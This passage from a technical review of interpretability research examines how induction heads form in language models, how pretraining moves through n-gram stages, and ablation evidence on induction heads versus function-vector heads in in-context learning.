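This boundary doesn't hold for natural text. In 64-token sequences of the web text, the frequency is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, so it predicts a score close to zero. Yet models trained on such sequences did form induction heads. One likely reason is that the artificial data apply the same recurrence rates to every token. In real text, a surname or technical term may recur very reliably, while "the" is followed by something different nearly every time. A minority of reliable tokens could be enough for the circuit to form, even if the average is low.

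Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition in natural text by choosing which 64-token passages to include. Including more passages with repeated bigrams led to a steeper rise and stronger heads. It had no significant effect on when the heads formed, but there were too few runs to rule one out. In the synthetic recall task, repetition clearly made the phase change happen earlier.

They then generated sequences from artificial Markov chains with 10,000 tokens. When repetition was high, heads formed for every chain in which the next token depended on the current one. Near the boundary, they formed only for the kind of chain that had both Zipf-distributed token frequencies and groups of tokens with similar successors. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a skewed distribution can help, but only where repetition is barely sufficient.

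Induction heads also become less common if another component can copy tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component for copying. On repeated random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 active induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. This result fits the gradient calculations for tokens that another part of the network already predicts.

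### N-gram stages in pretraining

Language models also learn to use increasingly long contexts, in stages that resemble those in the Markov-chain experiments. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 model snapshots with n-gram probabilities from the models' training data. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, trigrams and longer n-grams up to five words. As the predictions moved towards longer n-grams, they moved away from shorter ones, especially in larger models.

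A 2024 study by Nguyen found that simple rules based on n-grams in the training data could reproduce a model's top prediction for 68% to 79% of tokens, according to Michaelov and colleagues' summary. The procedure chose the best rule for each token separately, so the result shows how often some rule matches the model's prediction, but it doesn't show that the model uses that rule.

These n-grams come from the whole training corpus, whereas Edelman and colleagues' stages depend on counts within one sequence. After "Mrs", a corpus-wide bigram predictor favours common surnames, while an in-context bigram predictor favours "Dursley" if that name has followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Michaelov and colleagues' results are therefore much closer to the early learning of global bigrams in Bietti and colleagues' task than to the unigram plateau in the Markov-chain task.

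Their test also couldn't have revealed much in-context counting, because it measured predictions of words within single sentences, where few words repeat. The stages were nearly the same in transformers, Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, so whatever produces them doesn't depend on attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained the three architectures on identical sequences in the same order, and from update 80 on, the models' predictions had correlations of at least 0.93.

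### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning even in large models. In support, they found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the strict copying definition but also did more abstract things. One followed a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another, shown lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", attended to earlier lines of the same category and gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't establish how much of the model's in-context learning comes from these heads.

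The loss at later tokens is only one measure of in-context learning. Another is few-shot accuracy, which measures how well a model performs a task after a few examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with average values. In another test, they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%:

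| Task | Full model | 3% strongest induction heads removed | Only their induction attention blocked | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated pair of letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Detect a repeated final letter | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Classify pairs of words by category | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Removing about 31 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its performance to near chance on the first two tasks. Blocking the heads' attention pattern did most of the same damage, so they mattered mainly because of where they attended. In the third task, no example repeated the query's pair of words, so the heads must also match tokens that are similar but not identical. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable effect in a text-to-speech model, which could no longer learn the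 task from examples once its strongest induction heads were removed.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads and came to a different conclusion. A function-vector head represents the task itself, such as giving the antonym of a word. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

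In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2% as both induction heads and function-vector heads. But the strongest heads of either type usually scored higher on the other function than 90% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore reduce accuracy by also removing function-vector heads, which represent the task. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

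Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so some of the effect they measured may come from the latter. The tasks probably matter too, because recognizing an arbitrary letter pattern requires comparing tokens in the prompt, while a model has already learned antonyms in training and only has to identify the task. Redundancy may also hide some of the induction heads' contribution, as it did in Singh and colleagues' small networks.

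Yin and Steinhardt's results agree better with Olsson and colleagues' when the measure is the loss at later tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this loss more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. Induction heads therefore seem to matter more for predicting ordinary text from its context than for learning a new task from examples.

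The two mechanisms may be connected during training. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then lost that behaviour as they began to represent tasks. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction heads make it easier to learn the more abstract mechanism. In the experiments with a limited set of Markov chains, the induction circuit was also replaced, but by memorization.

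Copying also involves more than one kind of head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The word-level heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The small models capture only token-level copying, because their tokens have no meaning beyond their place in the sequence.

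Patterns that depend on more than one preceding token also require additional heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on sequences in which the next token depended on a longer context. Removing heads whose outputs indicated which set of transitions currently applied made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often and worsened the models' predictions. Removing the same number of other heads did much less damage. The constructions for higher-order chains collect the last few tokens in the first layer, whereas these models seem to use heads that recognize the current context more generally.

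### Checking the predictions

| Prediction from small models | Status in language models | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer needs two attention layers | confirmed | one-layer models had no phase change unless their keys included the preceding token |
| The circuit forms abruptly | confirmed in small models, less certain in large ones | few snapshots of the large models |
| The total loss has a long plateau first | contradicted | the loss keeps falling before the bump |
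| Global bigrams come before the induction head | supported | Olsson and colleagues, among others, found this order |
| Output, then matching, then previous-token attention | untested | nobody has supplied or frozen these parts separately while training on text |
| An in-context unigram solution delays the circuit | untested | n-gram studies use corpus-wide frequencies |
| Repetition helps the circuit form | confirmed for its strength, unclear for its timing | experiments with selected and artificial text |
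| Longer contexts delay the circuit | contradicted, at least up to about 2,000 tokens | fewer updates, although more tokens |

The first prediction applies only to standard transformers, as Mamba and the models with altered keys show. The third prediction could still hold for the tokens that an induction head would help to predict. The loss on these tokens may stay on a plateau while the total loss falls because the model is learning other things. The in-context learning score stayed low until the phase change and then rose quickly, which is consistent with this.

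The unigram delay is the most important untested prediction, because it is the main explanation for a long plateau in the Markov-chain experiments. Before the phase change, the predictions of Olsson and colleagues' models already improved over roughly the first 50 tokens of the context. Counting tokens could explain some of this, since a word that has occurred in a text is more likely to occur again, but so could recognizing the topic or the language. Researchers could test this by comparing the predictions of early snapshots with the token frequencies of each document, after accounting for corpus-wide n-grams.

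Even if language models clearly went through a unigram stage, that wouldn't show that the stage delays the induction circuit. Testing this would require an experiment like Edelman and colleagues', in which some models also train on shuffled documents, which keep their token frequencies but not their bigrams. If these models needed more ordinary text to form induction heads, that would suggest the delay extends to language, although the shuffled text might also slow training for other reasons. A second control group, also trained on words drawn from the whole corpus instead of from one document, could help separate the two effects.
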